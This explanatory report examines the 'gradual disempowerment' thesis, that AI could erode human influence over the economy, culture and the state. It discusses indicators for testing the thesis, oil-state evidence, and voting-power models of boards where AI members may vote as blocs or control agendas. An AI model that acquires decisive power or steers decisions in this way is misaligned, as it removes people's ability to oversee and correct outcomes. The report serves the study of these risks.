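# Measuring human influence as a test of gradual disempowerment by AI

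## What gradual disempowerment claims and why critics ask for a test

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in many small steps, each of which makes sense to whoever takes it. It doesn't require any AI system to plot against people, unlike the better-known scenario in AI safety, in which a powerful system seizes control suddenly, perhaps after a period of deception. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. That July, the same six authors published a version at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that the loss could become permanent and could even end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping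 it.

### The argument in six steps

The case that Kulveit and colleagues make rests on six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and markets, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to work at all.
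3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of steering weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Money buys political influence, for instance, and political influence brings in more money.
6. If enough of the systems drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, meaning unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

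The argument rests mostly on the need for human labour and thought. The authors call this implicit alignment, and they suspect that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For example, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they also do work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have made up around 60% for over a century. At present, neglecting people would therefore mean neglecting the economy's workforce and most of its customers.

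Similarly, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and represented, and it would have much less reason if it depended on taxes from AI profits instead. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is one of the six authors. In an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He noted that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. The 2025 paper makes the same argument from history. Societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs, a constraint that full automation would remove.

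Kulveit and colleagues expect people to let this happen mainly because of competition. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind a rival that does not. Duvenaud expects that giving an important job to a person will one day look irresponsible, much as letting a child perform surgery would now. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex work. The calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may do both the narrow tasks and the more complex work.

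In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin raised the obvious objection that people own the AI systems, so the profits will flow to people and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held the land and the political connections and still missed most of the new wealth. But he admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting a small rent forever. This is a considerable concession, since it leaves open how bad the outcome would be.

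### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Labour's share of income tends towards zero while people live on investments, government transfers or a basic income, and AI systems make a growing share of the economy's decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on.

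Human influence can grow in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of the total. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People then control twice as much as before, so whether they have gained or lost influence depends on the measure.

The distinction between absolute and relative disempowerment matters because some objections apply to only one of them. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, May 2025), a follow-up post to the paper, lists the most prominent counterarguments the paper had received. One is that total prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If that is right, it counts against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment. Duvenaud expects the early period to look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. He places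 the danger later, when the economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again.

### Why critics ask for a test

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it, whether or not the claim is in fact true. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim must be falsifiable to count as empirical. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it. Almost no observation would conflict with "AI might at some point leave people with less influence", because the claim gives no date or amount and "might" is compatible with any outcome.

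Gradual disempowerment, as first stated, may fall into this second group. Several of its steps are claims only about what might or could happen. A bigger problem is that the theory fits both rising and falling incomes. Rising incomes fit the relative version, which its authors say could be hidden by apparent prosperity, and falling incomes fit the absolute version. Statistics on living standards therefore cannot count against the theory as a whole, at least not for a long while.

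Early on, a commenter in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, asked for "a bit more concreteness" in the scenarios and the empirical claims, and got a sympathetic reply. Another reader, commenting on Douglas's post, said they could not form a coherent model of the thesis that both made sense and matched the paper, but allowed that they might be missing something. That reader was very probably Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, makes the same objection as that reader to a proposal to make people working with AI more productive, and refers to an earlier discussion of it. A comment under Douglas's post also links to Greenblatt's post. Greenblatt also doubts that the process would disempower all humans,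 though he finds it quite plausible that power would concentrate in a smaller group.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, goes further. It argues that the idea is "a useful lens" on two risks that people already worry about, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among humans, and is not an important separate risk. If so, a test would have to measure something that gradual disempowerment predicts and the other two do not.

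The proponents concede much of this. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the story is "very fuzzy" and concerns a distant future, which makes each specific version of it seem somewhat implausible. Douglas wrote that "clearly we didn't do a perfect job" of explaining what the problem involves beyond competition. These remarks don't show that the thesis is wrong, since a vague claim can be true and early warnings are often vague. But the vagueness makes it hard to tell exactly what people are accepting or rejecting, and those arguing over the thesis may not always have the same claim in mind.

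### Why a decline in values makes a poor test

Forecasting that society's values will get worse as AI takes over would make the claim definite but hard to test. The difficulty, which has little to do with AI, is that whoever checks the forecast later will judge by later values, and by those values things may well have improved.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud called the mechanism "a moral optical illusion". People see the past getting worse the further back they look, and they expect progress to continue. But if they measure progress by closeness to their own values, it must reverse after the present day, because any later change in values takes society further from theirs. The future therefore looks increasingly alien and wrong.

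The reasoning is simple enough to write down. Let *v(t)* stand for the values that prevail in year *t*, and let *d* be any measure of the distance between two sets of values. A judge who lives in year *T*, and who shares the values of that year, gives year *t* the score

−*d*(*v(t)*, *v(T)*).

A distance is never negative, and it is zero between a set of values and itself. The score therefore reaches its maximum at *t* = *T*, whatever happened before or afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one value stands at 20 in 1900, 60 in 2000 and 90 in 2100 on a scale from 0 to 100. The judges of 2000 and 2100 agree on every fact, but the judge of 2000 scores the three years −40, 0 and −30 and sees a rise followed by a decline, while the judge of 2100 scores them −70, −30 and 0 and sees unbroken progress.

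So if values change at all, a forecast of moral decline will come true by the standards of the people who made it and will look mistaken to people who hold the new values, regardless of what AI did.

Duvenaud said this in response to the argument that, since it would have been a mistake to let people a thousand years ago fix their values forever, it would also be a mistake to fix ours. He concluded that people should want to preserve their values, at least at some abstract level. He was not discussing tests, but the application to testing seems to follow from the same premise.

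Wiblin objected that the premise assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If there are such facts, ethics may resemble natural science, where beliefs frozen in the year 1000 would have been more wrong than today's, and the high point need not fall in the present. This is a fair objection to the illusion as a claim about morality. It helps the test less, because a researcher would still need to know the moral facts, and get others to agree on them, before scoring anybody's values against them. Individuals also often reject the values of their own time, and many of them see decline where the illusion predicts progress, so the argument applies only to a judge who shares the prevailing view.

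Some claims about values can be tested. Researchers can ask people the same survey questions in 2025 and 2050 and measure how much the answers change. But this doesn't show whether the change was for the worse. Nor does it show whether people changed their own minds or lost the ability to shape the culture that formed them, which is a question about influence.

### Who decides and what they value

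The proposed remedy is to measure who makes decisions rather than what they approve of. A researcher would ask who controls resources, whose choices determine what institutions do, and who could change those institutions. Two historians may disagree about whether Britain was right to widen the franchise in 1832 and still agree on who could vote before and after. Similarly, an observer in 2050 with very different morals could in principle check a 2025 forecast about influence. Some writers deny that any such measure is really neutral, but it at least avoids automatically rating the present highest, as a measure based on present values would.

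The original paper doesn't separate human influence from the satisfaction of human wants. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment, for both AI and societal systems, as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they decline to argue about whether the systems are "ethical or just". This avoids one kind of value judgement. But satisfaction still depends on what people want, whereas disempowerment, defined as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes, does not. The wording also changes slightly, from implicit alignment with human "interests" in the January abstract to human "preferences" in the ICML version. Preferences are easier to observe, because someone has to judge what a person's interests are.

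High satisfaction does not imply high influence, or the reverse. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a good long-run outcome probably involves handing most decisions to AI, provided that people would approve of how the AI had run things if it asked them. That world would score very well on satisfaction but might score close to zero on influence, depending on whether a refusal would have any effect. In another of his examples, short clickbait videos, viewers regret the time they spend watching, and producers know what they are making but lose their audience if they stop. People make all of these choices, yet few of them want the outcome.

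The confusion also affects the structure of the argument. Weaker human influence is a cause of misaligned institutions in the third step and a result of them in the sixth. This may be a real feedback loop, but testing it would require measuring influence and satisfaction separately and seeing which changed first. A researcher who tracked only satisfaction could miss relative disempowerment, since people might be content while it happened.

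Duvenaud leans towards the reading in terms of satisfaction. When Wiblin suggested that the theory was about human versus AI control, he replied that the paper is really about how aligned present institutions are and how they will become less so. That is a legitimate subject, but the paper's title and its final step concern power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that we have to settle what human disempowerment means before we can assess how likely it is. He uses two notions from philosophy, power over others and the power to do things.

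### Indicators and validity

Nobody can observe influence directly, so any test needs indicators, observable quantities that serve as signs of it. Labour's share of income is the most familiar candidate, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest others. An indicator is valid to the degree that it tracks what it is supposed to track.

A test of this kind is most likely to fail on validity. Suppose labour's share fell from 60% to 30%. This would be evidence of lost influence only if people lose influence when their work is worth less, which is one of the theory's claims that still needs to be established. People might keep their influence over the economy as shareholders or voters. They could also lose influence while labour's share stayed at 60%, if more and more employees merely approved decisions an AI had already made. If an indicator has low validity, neither a fall nor a steady level can show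 whether the theory is right.

In May 2025, Douglas set out the open questions: which features of the world are relevant, how to approximate them, how to combine them into a representative set, and how to allow for things that are important but hard to measure. He also worried that governments may themselves have an incentive to reduce human influence, which makes them awkward users of such a measure, and that any indicator that becomes a target may stop tracking what it once did. Of the projects on his list, this was the one he most wished he could do himself, though he was not working on it.

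## The view that human influence shows in shares of work, income, culture and government

The simplest way to measure human influence is to measure how much of the economy, culture and the state still depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues propose a list of such measures, based on their claim that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. If that is right, institutions should become less dependent on people before they start to serve them worse, so tracking this dependence would give researchers an early warning.

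### Why dependence might be an early sign

The case is strongest for governments. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. States had reason to build schools if they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Tax collection works mostly because people pay voluntarily.

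Voting rights can remain in law long after a government has stopped needing voters, so their loss may be a late sign of trouble. A fall in living standards may also be a late sign. Duvenaud illustrated this to 80,000 Hours with a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. The meals are as consistent with a farmer who is fattening the bird as with one who means well. A record of the meals would not have warned the turkey, but knowing how the farmer benefits from keeping turkeys might have.

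The approach also requires little new data collection, because statistical agencies already publish figures on pay, employment and tax receipts. A researcher can use these figures without first deciding whether society is going well.

However, people can be needed and still have little influence. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, who had almost no say in anything. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need from them. People can also have influence without working much. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians still court them. A defender of the view could reply that pensioners' votes count only because the state still depends on a working population. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and the metrics below all assume some version of it.

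### The economy

Labour's share of GDP is the part of national income that people receive as pay for work. It matters for human influence because people spend their pay, which steers what firms produce, and because workers who produce something valuable can threaten to strike or leave.

Labour's share of income may not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so wages would look healthy until quite late. Labour's share might fall sooner, if output grew faster than pay, which is a reason to prefer it to wages. But it could also hold up while people lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone,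 and the salary in such a team goes to its human member, so it still counts as labour income. A few very well-paid specialists could also keep labour's share high while most people lost their jobs.

For this reason Kulveit and colleagues want a separate AI share of GDP, distinct from both labour and capital. Let *W* be pay for human work, *A* the income that AI work generates and *K* all other income from capital, so that

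GDP = *W* + *A* + *K*,

and the AI share is *A* divided by GDP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *W* falls from 60 to 50 in an economy of constant size 100. If *A* has risen from 5 to 15, AI has probably replaced workers. If *A* is still 5 and *K* has risen from 35 to 45, then landlords or the owners of ordinary machinery have gained, and AI may have had little to do with it. Labour's share alone cannot separate these cases.

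Nobody pays an AI system, so *A* has to be estimated. The system's earnings go to the company that owns it, where accountants record them as capital income, or are included in the salary of the person using it. The estimate would depend, for example, on how much of a report written jointly by a person and an AI was credited to the AI. Treating *A* as a separate category also assumes that owners don't fully control their AI systems. If they do, *A* is a kind of capital income, and the influence belongs to the owners.

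An economy could also run largely on AI and still have a low AI share, because GDP values work at what buyers pay for it. If AI did nine-tenths of all legal research but competition pushed the price down to little more than the cost of electricity, *A* would stay small.

Two of the other proposed metrics measure control more directly. One is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, for example about hiring, investment and suppliers. These decisions directly determine where resources go. But the fraction depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If people approve ten mergers in a year and software sets a million prices, the human share is almost zero by number but might be large if decisions are weighted by importance. "Primarily" is also vague, since a board can vote on every proposal and always follow the AI's recommendation. Company accounts would not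 help much, because they record what a firm spent and not how it decided.

The other measure is the scale of unsupervised AI spending, meaning purchases that no person approves individually. Producers respond to spending, so if AI systems choose what to buy, production may begin to follow their choices. But some of this spending still carries out a person's wishes, as when an AI reorders groceries under a standing instruction. Trading algorithms could also dominate the total because they repeatedly buy and sell the same assets. A useful measure would have to exclude these repeated trades and record who set the budget and whether that person could cancel it.

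Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how wealth is divided between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people. This would show where investment is going but not who benefits, since ordinary workers' pension funds may own much of an automated industry.

### Culture

For culture, the main proposal is to measure the proportions of widely consumed content that people and AI create. The causal argument comes from the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas and customs as things that spread and compete. Until now, they have depended on people to survive and spread. A custom that badly harmed the communities practising it therefore tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on the damage. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, that limit weakens.

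*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture an even larger role. In its account, people get the values they govern by from their culture, so a distorted culture distorts politics, which leads to poor economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. This loop is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The paper states as established fact that recommendation algorithms have shifted election outcomes and eroded trust in institutions at the scale of whole societies, but it cites only one book chapter, from 2014. Until someone measures the links in the loop, a fall in human-made content is evidence about human influence on culture but only weak evidence about human influence on the state.

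The count can also mislead within culture. A novelist may use AI to carry out a plan that is entirely their own, while a human video-maker may produce whatever a recommendation algorithm rewards. Totals can also hide a change in a culture's standing. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous cultures of North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before but remain marginal within modern states. Human culture could similarly flourish while most of what shaped public life came from elsewhere.

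Another cultural metric is the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI. Friends and partners influence what people believe, so if AI fills those roles, whoever or whatever shapes the AI gains some of that influence. Prevalence is fairly easy to count. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to provide daily companionship for 15% of American adults by 2030, about two and a half times the share when the panel made its forecasts.

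The depth of people's attachment to AI is much harder to measure. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a post in which Douglas collects warning signs, describes an MIT study of a forum with 27,000 members devoted to AI partners. Some members had held wedding ceremonies, a quarter reported benefits such as less loneliness, and some reported dependency. The study shows that deep attachments exist, but people who join such a forum are hardly typical users. AI companies have data on far more people, but Douglas distrusts this data too because the companies have an incentive to adjust the categories. For instance, an OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT grouped relationships and personal reflection with games and role-play.

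Even good data on depth would not fully measure disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment within a particular situation from mere deference to an AI, so it would not be enough to record how often people follow an AI's advice. A patient who follows a sound diagnosis, for example, loses nothing by it. Researchers would need to find out whether the relationship changes people's judgement in ways they would reject, which a survey of how many people have AI friends does not measure.

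Kulveit and colleagues would add tests of how well AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. Such tests help forecast what AI could do to human influence, but they don't measure what it has already done, because a very persuasive model may have few users.

### Government

The list includes the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. A researcher might measure page count, cross-references or reading level. If citizens and their representatives cannot follow a law, they will struggle to notice what it does or object to it.

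Legal complexity is probably not a consistent indicator of human influence. AI could write laws in simple language after people had stopped drafting them, and then complexity would fall along with human influence. Most people already need a lawyer to deal with complicated law, but AI could explain long statutes to anyone who asked, so complexity might rise while more people understood the law. Testing a sample of citizens on what a new law requires would be slower than counting pages, but it would measure comprehension directly.

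The next area is the role of AI in legal processes, policy and the security services. In law and policy, replacing officials with AI reduces human influence because it removes their discretion, such as a judge's ability to show mercy or a civil servant's ability to question an instruction. But an AI system's title is a poor guide to its role. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister in 2025. Diella was previously a chatbot that helped citizens with online services, and the government apparently hoped it would gradually take on public procurement to reduce corruption. The appointment would have raised a count of AI ministers from zero to one, but the change in human influence depends on which contracts Diella can award and who can overrule it.

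The argument is more convincing for the security services. A government has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, or the population from which they come, and individual officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automating these forces would remove both restraints. A good measure would be how much force a government could use if its soldiers refused to cooperate. Counting people in uniform would not show this, since an army could automate its kitchens and transport without affecting anyone's power to refuse an order to shoot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment lacks a formal definition even within military AI, and suggests that time-series forecasting might detect a loss of control early once the concept is clearer.

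The last political indicator is how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. Unlike the others, it concerns influence itself. Researchers could examine, for example, how often policy changes after voters change the government. But a policy may follow public opinion because officials responded to that opinion, because they shaped it, or because officials and the public responded to the same event.

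### Attempts to build a set of indicators

Each indicator can mislead, so it makes sense to combine several into what Douglas called a "representative portfolio", with forecasts of the indicators as well as current values. He thinks rules against disempowerment are "basically doomed" in the long term but crucial in the short term, and he wanted the portfolio because good rules need barriers that regulators can recognise and enforce.

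Combining a portfolio of measures into one score still requires weights. Suppose labour's share falls from 60% to 50% while the human share of popular content rises from 50% to 56%. With equal weights, the combined score falls from 55 to 53. With a quarter of the weight on labour and three-quarters on content, it rises from 52.5 to 54.5. The choice of weights can therefore reverse the conclusion, and no statistical rule determines which weights are right. An average may also be the wrong summary, because if trouble in one system spreads to the others, a collapse in one deserves more attention than a small decline in all.

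Kulveit and colleagues therefore also recommend tracking the links between systems, such as the part AI plays in lobbying. Here too, a count of AI activity may miss the most important lobbying. Douglas writes in the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* that he often used AI lobbyists as an example of economic power turning into political power, but that "the truth is even more mundane". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI were putting $100 million into lobbying by humans.

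The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics on AI's influence over important functions of society, including three key indicators, and has a news feed. Its stated concern is that human participation and influence will decline, but its metrics measure the influence of AI. Human influence must fall as AI's rises only if the total is fixed, and it need not be. For example, a doctor with a good diagnostic system may have more influence over a patient's recovery than before, even though the AI has some as well.

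The most ambitious project is the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Jan Kulveit, Deger Turan and others were working on it. Turan, who co-wrote the original paper, is the chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting website. The idea was to write concrete questions so that experts and experienced forecasters could express their disagreements as numbers without having to write a paper.

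No such index seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes: one with 21 questions on the spread of AI through society, one with 8 on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board), and one with 40 on threats to democracy in the United States. So there is no public set of questions to assess, only the difficulties that Duvenaud described. He had suggested the rate of sexually transmitted disease as an indicator, since a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality. But it might also mean that public health measures had worked very well, or that people had found more fulfilling relationships in some new form. More generally, he said, a researcher has to define what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it.

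He also expected people to fight over the definitions. If a law reserved a tenth of GDP for humans, hybrids of people and machines would have a strong incentive to claim to be human. Metaculus already separates two definitions in its forecasts of world GDP per head five years after AGI. One question counts only biological humans, and the other includes "digital humans". The estimates were about $25,700 and $23,800 respectively, but each question had fewer than twenty forecasters, so the gap means little.

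An advantage of forecasting questions on Metaculus is that someone will later check the answers. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that established democracy indexes instead rely on expert opinion to a degree that may not convince a sceptic. But whoever writes the questions will favour what is easy to check. In Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), for example, forecasters estimate how many leaders will call their deployment "mature" in 2029. The answer could be 100% whether or not people still made the decisions, because the question is about how companies describe themselves.

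Other projects have similar limits. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss Metaculus forecasts of employment up to 2035. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) runs dashboards on jobs, AI adoption and signs that AI is transforming the economy. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) combines figures on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, energy for computing and changes in the labour market to see whether economic action is moving from humans to software and machines. It explicitly does not estimate AI's causal effects. These sources could supply much of the economic part of a portfolio, but they mostly measure the use of AI, which need not mean a loss of human influence.

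### What oil states show about dependence

The indicators matter only if institutions neglect people they no longer need. The closest historical test is the rentier state, where the government relies on income it receives directly from abroad, usually from oil, and few citizens help produce that income. If dependence on citizens keeps governments responsive, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

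Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil as the value of fuel exports divided by GDP, and used regression to separate its effect from that of other factors, such as Islam, that might explain the lack of democracy in the Middle East. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities, such as crops, did not. This difference is some of the best evidence for the view, because farming employs many people and its profits go mostly to private growers, while mines and oil wells employ few people and their profits go largely to the state.

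Ross also examined why. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so the public has less cause to demand representation. They can also buy support through public spending and pay for stronger security forces. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each explanation, but the link between tax and representation is uncertain. He quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that the government account for how it used the money. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

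Comparisons between countries can mislead because oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil, and a weak, undemocratic government may come to rely on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800. Their models included country fixed effects, which remove the influence of a country's constant features, such as its geography. They found no sign that growing reliance on resources undermined democracy. Of 53 resource-reliant states examined individually, they classed 45 as unaffected or better off and eight as possible victims of a resource curse.

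Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse from 1800 to the 1970s. But no country produced $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006, so most of the long record contains little information about oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if the threshold for counting as a producer was $500 per person.

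They also objected to the count of 53 states. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, but states without oil democratized more, so the oil states' gains alone don't show that oil was harmless.

They attribute the break to nationalisation. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and the money began to flow to rulers. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but he and Andersen used their critics' data and models, and the result held for any break year from 1982 to 1990. However, the years after 1980 include the collapse of communism, when a group of neighbouring countries, many with little oil, democratised at almost the same time. That may have widened the gap for reasons unrelated to oil.

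The pattern also fails in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman (2010) argues that fears about oil's effect on democracy are exaggerated for countries with an established oil industry.

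Norway is the best-known contrary case. In Ross's figures for 1995, its fuel exports were 13.46% of GDP, the sixteenth-highest share in the world, yet it has remained a democracy. According to the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, oil wealth of around $2 trillion now pays for about a quarter of government spending. A bestselling Norwegian book blames this wealth for high rates of sick leave, falling test scores and slow productivity growth. These may be real problems, but none of them is a loss of citizens' influence over the state.

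Norway is consistent with Andersen and Ross's claim that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic, because it was a democracy before it found oil. It is a harder case for the gradual disempowerment thesis, which predicts that existing democracies will decay once they no longer need their citizens. Norway is closer to that situation than Saudi Arabia is, because it began as a democracy. Still, three-quarters of Norwegian government spending is funded from sources other than oil, and the country needs its people to work. No oil state has stopped needing its people, since even the Gulf monarchies need human soldiers and officials. An AI-run state might not need them, so the oil record could understate the danger.

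The analogy with oil states gives less support to predictions of poverty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies it to states that would tax AI instead of workers, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which puzzled political scientists because they were so rich and yet had not become democratic. Their rulers spend heavily on their citizens, partly to keep them quiet, which resembles relative disempowerment much more than absolute. The paper's remedy is to tax AI early, before governments lose the incentive to look after people. But such a tax would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, which is the condition the paper warns about.

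The history of nationalisation suggests that the list of indicators from Kulveit and colleagues should also include the share of government revenue that comes from ordinary people's work and spending, and who controls the rest. Finance ministries already publish many of these figures. A country whose private AI companies kept most of their profits would resemble the oil producers before the 1970s, when oil had no clear effect on democracy. The companies themselves might still gain a great deal of influence. If the government owned those companies or took most of their profits, the country would be more like the oil producers after 1980.

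## The view that influence belongs to whoever can settle a decision

Figures on pay, taxes and content show how much institutions need people, but people can be needed and still have no say. A more direct approach is to ask which groups can settle decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take this approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They propose three metrics that they think can apply to many kinds of decisions in government, the economy and society. Their model covers collective decisions and leaves out choices that individuals make alone.

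### Decisive coalitions

The model rests on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. The field's best-known result is Arrow's theorem. It applies to any procedure that can rank three or more options whatever the members' preferences are. If the procedure respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how members compare those two, then it must make one member a dictator.

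*Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) recounts how Arrow introduced the idea of a decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive if the group chooses whatever the coalition's members all want. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Under Arrow's conditions, the members shared by two decisive coalitions are themselves a decisive coalition. Repeating this step shrinks the decisive group until only one person is left. Majority rule avoids this result, since two majorities may share only one member, who cannot decide anything alone. But majority rule can fail to produce a consistent ranking, which gives some power to whoever arranges the votes.

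Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. Roughly, these measure whether many groups or only a few can settle a decision, how many members it takes, and how many of those members are human.

They also describe three ways people lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and join the decisive groups. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

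### A board of five

Suppose a company's board has five members and decides by simple majority. Any three members can settle a decision and no two can, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

If the board drops two of its human members and hands their work to software, any two of the remaining three can settle a decision. In this case of disenfranchisement, the minimal coalition size falls from three to two, but every coalition is still entirely human, so a researcher who looked only at composition would miss the change.

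Giving AIs votes does change who makes up the winning coalitions. On a board of three humans and two AIs, one of the ten possible three-member majorities is all human and none is all AI. The humans can therefore pass a motion without any AI if they all agree, while the AIs always need a human. With two humans and three AIs, the reverse is true.

The Banzhaf index, an older measure of voting power that Lionel Penrose first devised in 1946, makes the same change look much smaller. To calculate it, a researcher goes through every possible combination of votes and counts how often each member is pivotal, meaning that changing their vote alone would change the result. A member's index is their share of all the pivotal votes. On a board of five, a member is pivotal when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of their 16 possible combinations. Every member is pivotal equally often, so each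 has a fifth of the total, and replacing the third human with an AI reduces the humans' combined share only from 60% to 40%.

The size of the loss depends on whether the AIs tend to vote together. An all-AI coalition matters a great deal if they do, but if they vote independently, three AIs are no more likely to agree than any other three members.

### AIs that vote alike

Copies of one model that read the same board papers might well vote the same way every time. Two such AIs are in effect one member with two votes. This pair is pivotal whenever the three humans disagree, which happens in six of the eight combinations of human votes. Each human is pivotal in two of the eight combinations of the other votes, when the pair votes one way and the other two humans vote the opposite way. The pair has six pivotal votes and the three humans together have six, so the human total is 50%. Three identical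 AIs have a majority by themselves, so no human is ever pivotal and the human total is zero.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Human index if AIs are independent | Human index if AIs are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 0% |
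| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

Correlation between the AIs therefore matters as much as their number. In practice it would probably be partial. Suppose three AIs vote as one with probability *q* and otherwise vote independently. Each of the two humans is then pivotal with probability

(1 − *q*) × 3/8,

which is about 38% if *q* is zero, 19% if *q* is a half and under 4% if *q* is nine-tenths.

People form blocs too. On a board with three independent AIs, two humans who always vote together raise their total from 40% to 50%. AIs may also vote with a particular person. If two AIs on a board with three humans always copy the chair, the chair controls three of the five votes and settles every decision. The human total is then 100%, all of it held by the chair. Greenblatt found this concentration of power quite plausible, and a single figure for human influence would not show it.

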